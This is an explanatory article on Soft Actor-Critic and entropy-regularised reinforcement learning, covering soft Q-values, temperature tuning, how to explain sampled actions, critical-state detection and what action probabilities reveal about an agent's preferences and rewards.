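# Explaining stochastic, high-entropy policies such as Soft Actor-Critic agents

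## Policies, entropy and how Soft Actor-Critic learns to act at random

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts itself to make high scores more likely. Explainable reinforcement learning methods aim to help people understand the resulting behaviour, for instance by identifying the moments when an agent's choice mattered most or the parts of its input that drove a decision. Many of these methods assume that an agent always does the same thing in the same situation. However, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*, produces agents that draw each action from a probability distribution, and its training objective rewards them for keeping that distribution wide. Taricco (2026),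 in the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls SAC the most influential deep reinforcement learning algorithm built on that objective.

### States, actions and values

Suppose an agent is driving a car on a motorway. The state s is the information the agent has at one moment: the car's speed, its lane and the gaps to the cars around it. The action a is what the agent does next. In a simple version, there are three discrete actions (keep the lane, move left, move right). In a more realistic one, the action consists of two continuous numbers, steering and acceleration, each between −1 and 1. After every action, the agent receives a reward r and enters a new state. In this example, the reward is 1 point for each second at a sensible speed and −100 for a collision.

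The return is the sum of the rewards still to come. Practitioners usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, because the far future is hard to predict and makes returns noisy (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.99, a car that collects a point a second forever has a return of 100.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The plain Q-value of an action is the expected return if the car takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. It therefore depends on the policy, so pulling out to overtake has a lower Q-value if the car will drive badly afterwards. Suppose that in one state the plain Q-values are 95 for keeping the lane, 94 for moving left and 89 for moving right, where a lorry is close. If the policy gives these actions probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the value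 of the state is the weighted average of the Q-values, 93.25.

### Entropy

Policy entropy measures how spread out the action distribution is in one state. For discrete actions the formula is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

with the sum running over the actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The 50/25/25 policy has an entropy of 1.04 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely actions. A near-deterministic policy that keeps its lane 98% of the time and splits the rest evenly has 0.11. A policy that always takes the same action has exactly 0, and no discrete policy can go lower.

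Continuous actions need differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral over a probability density. Unlike discrete entropy, it can be negative, and a value of zero doesn't mean there is no randomness. A car that steers uniformly at random over the whole range from −1 to 1 has a differential entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it steers uniformly over a window of width 1, half the range, the entropy is zero. If the window is only 0.1 wide, the density is 10 and the entropy is −2.30 nats. Differential entropy also depends on units. If the same steering is measured in degrees, from −30 to 30, every entropy rises by 3.4 nats, although the car drives exactly as before.

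### Rewarding the agent for spread

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for entropy at every step:

J(π) = expected sum over time of [ r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)) ],

with later terms discounted as before. The entropy temperature α sets the exchange rate between reward points and nats. As α goes to zero, the ordinary objective comes back.

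The bonus changes what an action is worth. The soft Q-value counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards, and it obeys the soft Bellman equation, which ties the worth of an action now to the worth of the state that follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × expected V(s′)

V(s) = average over the policy's actions of [ Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) ]

The average of −log π is the entropy, so the soft value V is the mean soft Q-value plus α times the entropy in that state. As Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind Your Entropy*, the soft Q-value includes the entropy bonus only from the next step on, because the present action is already fixed. A lane change into open road has a higher soft Q-value than one into a tight gap, even when the expected rewards are equal, because open road leaves many later actions acceptable.

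Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, set out the form that the best policy takes under this objective. It is a Boltzmann distribution, the formula by which physicists relate the energy of a state to its probability:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s), or in short π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/α).

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we treat the three motorway figures, 95, 94 and 89, as soft Q-values, the policy depends on α as follows.

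| α | Keep lane | Move left | Move right | Policy entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.002 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.142 | 1.00 |

The policy depends only on the gaps between Q-values relative to α, so adding 1,000 to all three Q-values doesn't change it. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by ten. In the first SAC paper, Haarnoja and colleagues therefore left α out of the formulas and tuned the scale of the rewards for each task instead. When the rewards were too small, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit them, but when they were too large, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions.

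The maximum-entropy objective rewards future entropy as well as entropy at the current step, so the agent favours actions that lead to states where it can act randomly later. Haarnoja and colleagues distinguish this from applying the exponential formula to plain Q-values, which makes the choice at each step random but doesn't take future entropy into account.

### The SAC algorithm

For three lanes, Z(s) is the sum of three numbers. For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral over every possible combination of steering and acceleration, and for a robot with twenty joints that integral is intractable, as *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains. SAC avoids computing it by using a second network, the actor, which has a simple form and is trained to approximate the Boltzmann distribution. The networks that estimate soft Q-values are called critics.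 "SAC" now usually refers to the version in the second 2018 paper, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, which dropped a separate network for state values and added automatic adjustment of α.

The agent first gathers experience by sampling an action, observing the reward and the next state, and storing the whole transition in a replay buffer, a large memory from which training draws random batches. Old experience stays useful because the critics can learn from individual transitions, no matter which earlier version of the policy produced them.

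For each stored transition the algorithm then samples a fresh action a′ in the next state and computes a target for the critics:

y = r + γ [ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Soft Actor-Critic uses two critics because learned Q-values contain errors, and an actor that seeks high values will favour actions whose values are overestimated. Taking the smaller of two separately trained estimates counteracts this. The Q-values in the target come from slow-moving copies of the critics, so the target doesn't jump with every update. Suppose the car earns 1 point, the two copies give 95 and 97, α is 0.2 and the log-density of the sampled action is 1.5. Both critics then move towards a target of 1 + 0.99 × (95 − 0.3) = 94.75. The entropy term is a small penalty here because the density at the sampled action is above 1.

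The actor takes in the state and outputs two numbers for each action dimension, a mean μ and a spread σ. An action is

a = tanh(μ + σ × noise),

where the noise comes from a standard normal distribution and tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For steering with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, a noise value of 1 gives a = 0.46 and a noise value of −1 gives a = −0.10: same state, same network, and the car turns the other way. Squashing distorts the density, so the algorithm corrects the log-probability by subtracting log(1 − a²) for each dimension.

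To improve the actor, SAC moves it towards the Boltzmann distribution that the current critics imply. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log-probability between two distributions, here averaged over the actor's own samples:

average of [ log π(a|s) − Q(s,a)/α + log Z(s) ]

Z(s) doesn't depend on the actor, so we can drop it from the loss. Multiplying the remaining terms by α gives the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a). The actor lowers this loss by choosing actions with high soft Q-values without concentrating too much probability on any of them. Because the noise comes from outside the network, we can use calculus to find how a small change in μ or σ would change the action and, through the action, the Q-value.

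The result is a projection, the distribution of the permitted shape that is nearest to the Boltzmann distribution, though it may still differ considerably. Haarnoja and colleagues list among the advantages of the maximum-entropy objective that the policy gives equal probability to equally attractive actions. This is true of the Boltzmann distribution, but not necessarily of its projection. Suppose there is a slow lorry ahead and both neighbouring lanes are free, so that steering left and steering right are equally good and going straight on is bad. The Boltzmann distribution then has two humps, while a Gaussian has only one. Squashing the Gaussian can pile probability up at the two ends of the range, but it can't put humps at two chosen places inside it. Taricco notes that a KL divergence taken in this direction tends to concentrate on a subset of the high-value actions, so a standard SAC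 car will probably pick a side and vary around it. Within a single step, the width of the actor's distribution therefore mostly reflects how much imprecision one course of action tolerates, and is poor evidence that the agent has several distinct plans.

### Target entropy

Choosing α by hand is awkward, since the right value depends on the size of the rewards and changes as the agent improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore restated the problem as finding the policy with the highest return whose average entropy is at least some target. In this version α is the Lagrange multiplier for the entropy constraint, and the algorithm adjusts it continually. It raises α when the average entropy of the sampled batch is below the target, which gives randomness more weight, and lowers α when the entropy is above the target.

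The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, so −2 for steering and acceleration and −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motors. This is less random than "maximum entropy" suggests. An entropy of −1 per dimension equals that of an even spread over a window 0.37 wide, about 18% of the range. The maximum per dimension is 0.69. SAC agents are high-entropy only compared with agents that always take the same action in a given state.

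SAC adjusts a single α based on the policy's average entropy over many states. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this form so that the policy could be more deterministic where good and bad actions differ clearly. (A later section discusses what this implies for critical states.) Zhan and colleagues object that SAC enforces a uniform target in all states, but the equations don't support this. The average entropy has little to do with the task. It stays near a target that the designers set, and only the variation around it can carry information about particular states.

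That number varies widely in current work:

- *FastDSAC* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, uses a target of 0.
- *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) sets −1.8 for an underwater robot that follows pipelines, and stops α from falling below 0.018.
- *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) gives as "vanilla" SAC a version whose target falls during training, which makes the policy steadily less random.
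- Zhan and colleagues multiply the usual negative target by 20 for two simulated robots that fall over easily. For the humanoid, with 17 action dimensions, that comes to an average of −340 nats a step, in effect a request for near-deterministic behaviour.

Implementations also vary in other ways. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) averages the two critics instead of taking the smaller. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026), which uses SAC's temperature tuning in a different algorithm, replaces the entropy target with a target standard deviation on the grounds that it is easier to interpret. To tell how random an agent is, one therefore needs more information than the label "SAC", namely the target entropy, the final α and, better still, entropies measured in the states of interest.

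### Why designers want randomness

When an agent can observe everything relevant, some deterministic policy always achieves the highest return. Randomness reduces reward, so using it requires some other justification.

The main argument for acting at random is exploration. A car that always keeps its lane never learns the value of overtaking. Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with a deterministic variant on a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, training each five times from different random starting points. SAC's results were similar across runs, while the variant's differed greatly. However, the variant both dropped the entropy terms and replaced learned noise with fixed noise, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. On the easier tasks, the variant performed about as well as SAC.

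Another argument for training with random actions is robustness, because an agent that has practised with imprecise actions has also practised recovering from them. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours, and it then also walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down steps. They credit entropy maximisation, which is plausible, but they didn't test a robot trained without the entropy term on the same obstacles.

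For tasks with several good solutions, Haarnoja and colleagues wanted policies that learn "all of the ways of performing the task", partly because such a policy is a good starting point for training on something more specific. Their 2017 method used a more flexible sampling network than SAC's Gaussian, so SAC gets only part of this benefit.

Near-deterministic agents get their exploration from outside the policy. A deep Q-network (DQN), the standard method for discrete actions, estimates a Q-value for every action and takes the action with the highest. During training it picks a random action a small percentage of the time. TD3, a close relative of SAC for continuous actions, has an actor that outputs a single action, to which the training procedure adds Gaussian noise. Removing the noise leaves the policy unchanged. SAC trains the action distribution itself, and its critics estimate the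 value of each state for an agent that will keep sampling from that distribution. DQN estimates values as if the agent will take the best action at every later step. An SAC agent can therefore give a motorway lane beside a crash barrier a lower value than a DQN agent would, because its estimate includes the risk that its own random steering will later hit the barrier.

Neither approach scores higher on every task. In benchmarks by Zhan and colleagues, SAC scored 9,336 to TD3's 5,632 on a simulated humanoid, but 2,483 to TD3's 3,569 on a one-legged hopper. The test scores in both 2018 SAC papers come from executing the policy's mean action instead of sampling.

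## What there is to explain when an action was sampled

In the state with the lorry close on the right, the motorway car with α = 5 keeps its lane with a probability of 47%, moves left with 39% and moves right with 14%. Suppose we put the car in exactly this state ten times and its actions are keep, left, keep, keep, left, right, left, keep, left and keep. After the sixth run, a passenger asks why the car moved towards the lorry.

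The Boltzmann formula fully explains why the probability of moving right was 14%. The soft Q-values are 95 for keeping the lane, 94 for moving left and 89 for moving right, so keeping the lane is exp(1/5) = 1.2 times as probable as moving left and exp(6/5) = 3.3 times as probable as moving right. But the same explanation applies to the nine runs in which the car did something else, so it can't explain why the sixth run turned out differently.

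Someone who questions a randomised agent may be asking about the action distribution in a state, the action the agent drew from it, or the outcome of a whole run. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers in a similar way, by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Separating the distribution in a state from the action taken there matters when actions are sampled, but has little point when the policy is nearly deterministic. Saulières lists maps of the pixels that affect an agent's output among the methods for explaining an action. If that output is a set of probabilities, such a map explains the distribution but not why a particular action was drawn from it.

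An outcome depends on many draws, and usually on chance in the environment as well. At α = 1, the car moves towards the lorry only 0.18% of the time in any one state, but if a journey contains 100 such states, 17% of journeys will include at least one such move. Explaining outcomes therefore takes many rollouts (or, for a language model, many resampled answers, which a later section covers). *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds* (Jang, Yang and Choi, 2025) mentions a method that divides a run's return into the part due to the agent's actions and the part due to randomness in the environment. When the policy is sampled, the agent's part also includes luck, because a good action may have been a lucky draw.

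### Whether a chance event can have an explanation

Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly using atoms and infections as examples. Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. If the laws are deterministic, we deduce the event from the laws and the circumstances. If the laws are statistical, they and the circumstances must make the event highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a patient, Jones, who takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers. On Hempel's account, the penicillin explains his recovery if most patients who take it recover, but not if fewer than half do. Mellor (1976) similarly held that the onset of a smoker's cancer is not well explained if its probability is below one half.

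By this standard, the car's action at α = 1 has an explanation if it keeps its lane (73%) but not if it moves left (27%). At α = 5 no action reaches 50%, so nothing the car does in this state has an explanation. With continuous steering, no action has an explanation in any state, because every exact steering value has a probability of zero.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, raised the same difficulty with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black. On Hempel's view, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. We also can't explain why it stopped at any particular red stop, even though it had to stop at one of them to land on red.

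Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, rejected the idea that an explanation must show the event to have been expected. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and only its bias and the toss affect the result, then an explanation that states both leaves out nothing relevant, and we understand heads and tails equally well. Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same facts explain an event when it happens and its absence when it doesn't. Richard Jeffrey, whom Railton quotes, wrote that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". Jeffrey made an exception for events probable enough to treat as certain, and Railton objected that this reintroduces Hempel's preference for high probabilities.

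Railton's own model has three parts. His example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle, which is very improbable in any short interval because such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average. We first derive from quantum theory a law that gives the probability of decay for every such nucleus. We then apply the law to this nucleus to get its probability of decay. Finally, we add that the nucleus did decay. For the car, the Boltzmann formula and the three Q-values give a 14% probability of moving right, and we add that this action was sampled on the sixth run.

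The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a more modest view to James Woodward. If the same facts "explain" both heads and tails, perhaps they explain neither, and statistical theories explain only probabilities. This disagreement matters less for reinforcement learning than one might expect, because Railton and Woodward would give the passenger much the same information and differ about whether it explains the action or only its probability.

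### Why this action rather than that one

The passenger probably wants to know, more specifically, why the car moved right rather than keeping its lane. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. To answer a "rather than" question, we cite something in that history that would have been missing from the history of the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University had invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it doesn't answer the question because it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. When the outcome is a matter of chance, everything that led up to it would also have led up to the alternative. Lewis concludes that we can explain why a chance event happened but never why it happened rather than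 another, whatever the probabilities. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, replies that even an explained chance event happens, in one sense, for no reason.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls positions like Lewis's an untenable compromise, because if chance events can be explained at all, so can contrasts between them. Hitchcock counts a fact as relevant to a contrast if it changes the probability of the actual outcome, given that one of the two happened. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, finds this test too weak, because any fact that passes it for "why A rather than B?" also passes it for "why B rather than A?" Sober requires the causes to make the actual outcome more probable than the alternative, so a coin's being fair doesn't explain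 why it landed heads rather than tails.

The three positions give different results when the car moves left. Suppose a slow van pulls in ahead and lowers the Q-value of keeping the lane from 99 to 95. Among the cases where the car either keeps its lane or moves left, the share of left moves then rises from 27% to 45%. By Hitchcock's test, the van is relevant to why the car moved left rather than keeping its lane. Sober would disagree because keeping the lane is still more probable. Lewis would also disagree, because the van would have been equally part of the history if the car had kept its lane. Sober would accept the Q-values as an explanation of why the car moved left rather than right, since they make left more probable (39% against 14%), but Lewis still wouldn't. If the car moves right, its least probable action, Sober's rule allows no explanation of why it did that rather than keep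 its lane or move left.

Sober's rule seems the best guide for writing explanations of agents. It rules out the most tempting mistake, which is to present the action taken as the one the agent rated best when it rated another at least as highly. Hitchcock's kind of fact is still worth reporting if the wording is right. A designer can truthfully tell the passenger that the van raised the share of left moves from 27% to 45%, as long as the message doesn't suggest that the van determined the move.

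Railton's model covers only truly indeterministic processes, but most programs get their noise from a pseudo-random generator, which computes a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The car's program might draw a number between 0 and 1, keep the lane if it is below 0.47, move left if it is between 0.47 and 0.86, and otherwise move right. If the sixth number was 0.91, that is a true answer to why the car moved right rather than keeping its lane. Even Lewis should accept this answer, because a draw of 0.91 would not have been in the history of keeping the lane. But the passenger learns nothing about driving from it. (Developers can make better use of the recorded number by holding it fixed while they change something else, as a later section describes.) The philosophical dispute therefore applies to a software agent only when we describe the agent by its policy and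 leave out the generator. Sober allows for this, since he thinks probabilities between 0 and 1 are compatible with underlying determinism.

### What makes a distribution broad

The action distribution has causes that an investigator can look for, whatever we conclude about single draws. A useful test is to force each action in turn from the same state, let the agent follow its own policy afterwards, and compare the average returns over many rollouts.

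The simplest cause is that the actions are equally good. On an empty road, steering at 0.02 may be no better or worse than steering at 0.05. Forcing either action then gives the same return, and the journeys that follow are similar.

A state with several good options also gives equal returns. With a slow lorry ahead and free lanes on both sides, the car does equally well whether we force it left or right, but it takes different paths, and steering in between does worse. Average returns for the two good actions can't distinguish this case from one where the choice of action doesn't matter, so the investigator also has to compare the paths and try the actions in between.

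The entropy bonus, by contrast, keeps probability on actions that the agent's own critics rate lower. At α = 5, the car moves right 14% of the time, although the Q-value of moving right is 6 points lower than that of keeping its lane. With the same Q-values, lowering α to 1 would cut the 14% to 0.18%, whereas two actions with equal Q-values would remain equally probable at any α. Because SAC holds the average entropy near a target, the bonus is always one of the causes of its randomness, and the other causes mostly affect which states have broader distributions than average.

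Too little training can also leave probability on bad actions, but in this case the critics may not yet assign them lower values. The investigator would find that the forced actions differ widely in their rollout returns but only slightly in the critics' estimates. The rollout returns must include the entropy bonuses to be comparable with soft Q-values. Further training should narrow the action distribution in such states, and agents trained from different random starting points will probably differ in how they treat these states.

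Acting randomly can be an agent's best option when relevant information is hidden from it. Jang and colleagues describe tasks in which different situations look identical to the agent. Suppose a robot without memory sees the same blank wall at two junctions, and must turn left at one and right at the other. If it always turns left, it gets stuck at the second junction, but if it picks at random, it eventually gets through both. An investigator can test for this by sorting the recorded decisions by junction and checking whether one action is clearly better at each. Retraining the robot with a sensor that tells the junctions apart should narrow its action distribution.

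In games, agents may need to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) is to play each move a third of the time. This randomness is hard to tell from indifference, because all three moves have the same expected return against an opponent at equilibrium. The difference shows only when the opponent can learn. If we force an agent to play rock every time, such an opponent will soon play only paper, whereas a car on an empty road does no worse if it always steers at 0.02.

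### Which policy is running

An explanation of the action distribution may still not describe how the agent acts after training, because many developers sample actions only during training. Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control*, trained an SAC agent to decide how many steps ahead a controller should plan. For testing, they set the agent's spread σ to zero because this "tends to give better performance".

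Jang and colleagues tested how far such a switch changes results, though not for SAC. They trained 40 agents, five for each of eight Atari video games, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also learns a stochastic policy, with a small entropy bonus. They then ran every agent for 100 episodes under each of eleven methods of choosing actions. One method always took the most probable action. Five sampled at temperatures T from 0.1 to 10, where T = 1 is the policy as trained and lower values concentrate it on the most probable actions. This temperature is applied after training and is separate from α. Another method flattened the distribution while keeping the actions' ranking, and the remaining four dropped the one or two least probable actions before sampling.

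| Game | Most probable action | Policy as trained (T = 1) | Best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | 1,106 (T = 0.5) |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | 98.2 (most probable action) |
| Breakout | 154 | 205 | 242 (T = 0.5) |
| Enduro | 775 | 678 | 787 (T = 0.1) |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.1 (T = 1, one action dropped) |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 13,740 | 31,318 (T = 0.1) |
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 (most probable action) |
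| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | 3,894 (most probable action) |

Deterministic play was best in three of the eight games, and some randomness was best in the other five. This count is biased toward randomness, because ten of the eleven methods involved some and so had more chances to win by luck. The gain in Enduro is under 2% and could easily be noise, and the gain in Freeway is 3%. The gains of 57% in Breakout and 37% in Kung-Fu Master are much less likely to be noise. The policy exactly as trained was not the best choice in any of the games.

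Randomness often, but not always, made scores more variable. In Breakout, the standard deviation fell from 96% of the mean under deterministic play to 59% at T = 0.5. Jang and colleagues' abstract reports that this ratio rose from 0 to 290% in Pong, but the 290% comes from one of the flattened distributions, whose mean score was close to zero. Ordinary sampling in Pong gave 3%.

Jang and colleagues suggest that a little randomness frees agents from repetitive loops, or helps when the screen doesn't show everything, such as an object's speed. The second suggestion is weaker than it looks, because their agents received the last four frames, which contain information about speed.

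For the games in which randomness hurt, they blame the value network, which estimates the expected return from each state. After improbable actions, the reward and the next state were usually worth less than the network had predicted, and they infer that it had overfitted to the agent's usual actions. This doesn't follow, because the value of a state is an average over the policy's actions, so a worse-than-average action leads to a shortfall even when the value network is perfect.

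Jang and colleagues leave the question open for SAC, but they think it plausible that an agent trained to act randomly would lose less from sampling, or even gain. Bøhn and colleagues' remark suggests the opposite, but it concerns a single application.

For explanation, the size of the score difference matters less than whether the two rules produce different behaviour, which they can. At α = 5 the motorway car changes lane in 53% of its visits to the state with the lorry. If the developers make it take the most probable action, it will never change lane there, and an explanation of why it often does will not apply. Runs under the two rules also reach different states. Sampled runs contain wobbles and recoveries that never occur when the car executes its mean action, while mean-action runs may contain loops that a random action would have broken. The critics' values are also estimates for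 the sampling agent, so the car may go on avoiding a crash barrier after the developers have switched off the random steering that made the barrier dangerous. Anyone who explains an agent should therefore collect evidence under the rule the agent will use in practice, and name that rule.

The mean action can also be one that the agent almost never took in training. Suppose a thin post stands in the middle of a wide road, and the car can safely pass on either side. The actor has a mean μ of 0 and a spread σ of 0.5, and the car hits the post only if it steers between −0.01 and 0.01. Sampled steering then hits the post 1.6% of the time. At −100 points for a collision, this lowers the return by 1.6 points on average, which the extra entropy may outweigh if α is high enough. With sampling switched off, the car always steers at exactly 0 and hits the post every time. A wide obstacle such as a lorry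 is less likely to cause this problem in SAC, because a distribution centred on it would lose too much return during training.

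## Why entropy regularisation gives an agent critical states

When an agent's actions vary widely in some states and hardly at all in others, the contrast may show people which of its decisions deserve attention. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) built a method of explanation on this idea in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They observe that in most states of most tasks, the agent's next action makes little difference to the outcome. For example, a car on an empty highway can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift to one side. But if the vehicle directly in front brakes hard, the car must slow down at once. Huang and colleagues call a state like this critical. They propose showing people what an agent does in its critical states, so that people can decide whether to use it and when to take over (a later section covers the user studies).

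This requires telling the two kinds of state apart, which can be impossible if the agent is trained for return alone. Suppose that on the empty road, keeping the lane has a Q-value of 95 and drifting has 94.9, while behind the braking vehicle, slowing down has 95 and carrying on has −5. The policy with the highest return takes the better action with 100% probability in both states, so its probabilities alone don't show which state is critical. Huang and colleagues write that such policies may be "essentially deterministic, treating all states as critical".

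An entropy bonus leads the agent to act more randomly on the empty road than behind the braking vehicle, because randomness reduces expected return much more behind the vehicle. An even mix of two actions has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which earns a bonus of 0.69 points at α = 1. The mix reduces expected return by 0.05 points on the empty road, which is less than the bonus, and by 50 points behind the braking vehicle, which is far more.

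### Two tests

Huang and colleagues give two definitions of a critical state, each with a threshold t that the user chooses. The entropy test marks a state if

H(π(·|s)) < t,

and the Q-gap test marks it if

max Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a) > t.

The average in the Q-gap test weights every action equally, however rarely the agent takes it, so the test compares the best action with one picked uniformly at random. In the state with the lorry, the Q-values are 95, 94 and 89, so the gap is 2.33 points.

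The argument against return-only training applies only to the entropy test. A DQN agent always takes its best action, but its Q-values for the empty road would still be 95 and 94.9, so the Q-gap test would correctly not mark that state as critical. Huang and colleagues recommend their approach for any policy trained with a maximum-entropy method, but the Q-gap test should work for any agent with a reliable critic.

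Huang and colleagues could apply either test to the SAC agents they trained to steer a car through simulated highway traffic. Each agent's only action was a change in steering angle between −1 and 1. The entropy test can handle continuous actions directly, but for the Q-gap test they had to divide the range into 200 values. A grid this fine would need 40,000 points to cover both steering and acceleration, and for a robot with twenty joints one would have to sample random actions instead.

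They found the Q-gap test more reliable, though they report no figures. They argue that a policy may learn to exploit features of the environment to raise its entropy, and give action clipping as an example. Suppose a simulator treats every steering command above 1 as exactly 1, and the actor outputs a Gaussian with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Its entropy is 1.42 nats, which looks very random, yet practically every sample turns the wheel fully to the right. The agent collects the entropy bonus while the car does the same thing each time. The Q-gap test is less vulnerable to this because it compares the critics' values at different points inside the permitted range.

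Current versions of SAC close this loophole with tanh squashing. Haarnoja and colleagues compute the log-probability after squashing, so commands that crowd together near full lock have low entropy. Similar loopholes can remain within the command range, for example if a motor ignores small commands or reaches its limit early.

### Reading preferences from probabilities

For a policy that is exactly optimal under the maximum-entropy objective, we can derive how its probabilities relate to the stakes. Such a policy has the Boltzmann form π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s), where Q is the soft Q-value. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

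α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − α log Z(s).

The soft value V(s) is the policy's average of Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s). By the line above, this quantity equals α log Z(s) for every action, so its average does too. Therefore V(s) = α log Z(s), and

α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

If we subtract this equation for one action from the same equation for another, V(s) drops out:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = α log [ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ].

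At α = 5, the motorway car keeps its lane 47.2% of the time and moves right 14.2% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.2, and multiplying it by α gives the difference between the soft Q-values, 6 points. If the car always kept its lane, we could infer only that no other action is better, not how much worse moving right would be.

A noisier agent is more informative, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result about people who compare pairs of runs and say which is better. If people make mistakes at Boltzmann rates, which are higher when the runs are closer in value, their answers determine the reward more tightly than perfect answers would. This is because the error rate shows how far apart two runs are in value, whereas perfect answers give only their order.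 The result requires unlimited data and errors of exactly this form.

With limited data, the accuracy of our estimates depends heavily on the temperature. From 100 recorded visits to the lorry state at α = 5, we could estimate the 6-point difference with a standard error of about 1.5 points. At α = 0.1, the car moves left about once in 22,000 visits and right about once in 10²⁶. The equation still holds, but no realistic recording would be long enough to estimate the difference, so an investigator would have to read the log-probabilities from the network.

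Which Q-values the equation returns depends on how the agent counts entropy bonuses. If the agent's returns include them, the equation gives soft Q-values. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) notes that policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, then learn soft Q-values too, up to an additive constant. Many policy gradient agents, however, get a bonus only for entropy in the current state, and their returns contain only rewards. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) shows that once such training has settled, differences in log-probability equal differences in plain Q-values divided by α. The proof is exact only if the policy stores a separate number for every action in every state, so with a neural network the relation is at best approximate.

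In SAC, log-probabilities only approximate the agent's preferences, mainly because the actor is a squashed Gaussian. Ignoring the squashing, a Gaussian's log-density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so the log-probabilities always imply a smooth, symmetrical drop in value, even if the critics have learned that there is a crash barrier on one side. An investigator with access to the critics should therefore take preferences from them.

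The derivation also connects the two tests. For an exactly soft-optimal policy,

max Q − average Q = α × (max log π − average log π),

with both averages giving all actions equal weight. Someone who knows α and has the full set of probabilities can therefore run the Q-gap test without a critic.

### From preferences back to rewards

If action probabilities reveal differences in soft Q-values, they may also reveal the rewards behind those values. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Its results matter most to an outsider who has only recordings of the agent, since the developer who trained it already knows the reward.

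Deterministic behaviour says very little about rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere would make any behaviour optimal. So would any positive reward for the action observed in each state and zero for the others. For an entropy-regularised policy, they prove that the choice is much narrower. Take the policy, the discount factor and α as known, and pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then fits both the policy and v as its soft value:

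r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(s′).

The policy doesn't determine v, because there are more rewards to find than independent probabilities. With 1,000 states and three actions, there are 3,000 rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 2,000 independent numbers, which leaves 1,000 unknowns, one per state. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether the car stays in a lane for a reward it gets now or for one it expects later.

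Skalse and colleagues describe the same freedom as the set of reward changes that leave the policy unchanged. One is potential shaping, which adds reward for entering a state and subtracts reward for leaving it, with the amounts adjusted for discounting. If rewards may also depend on the next state, they can shift between possible next states as long as their average stays the same. Far more changes leave a deterministic optimal policy unchanged, since they only need to keep the best actions best.

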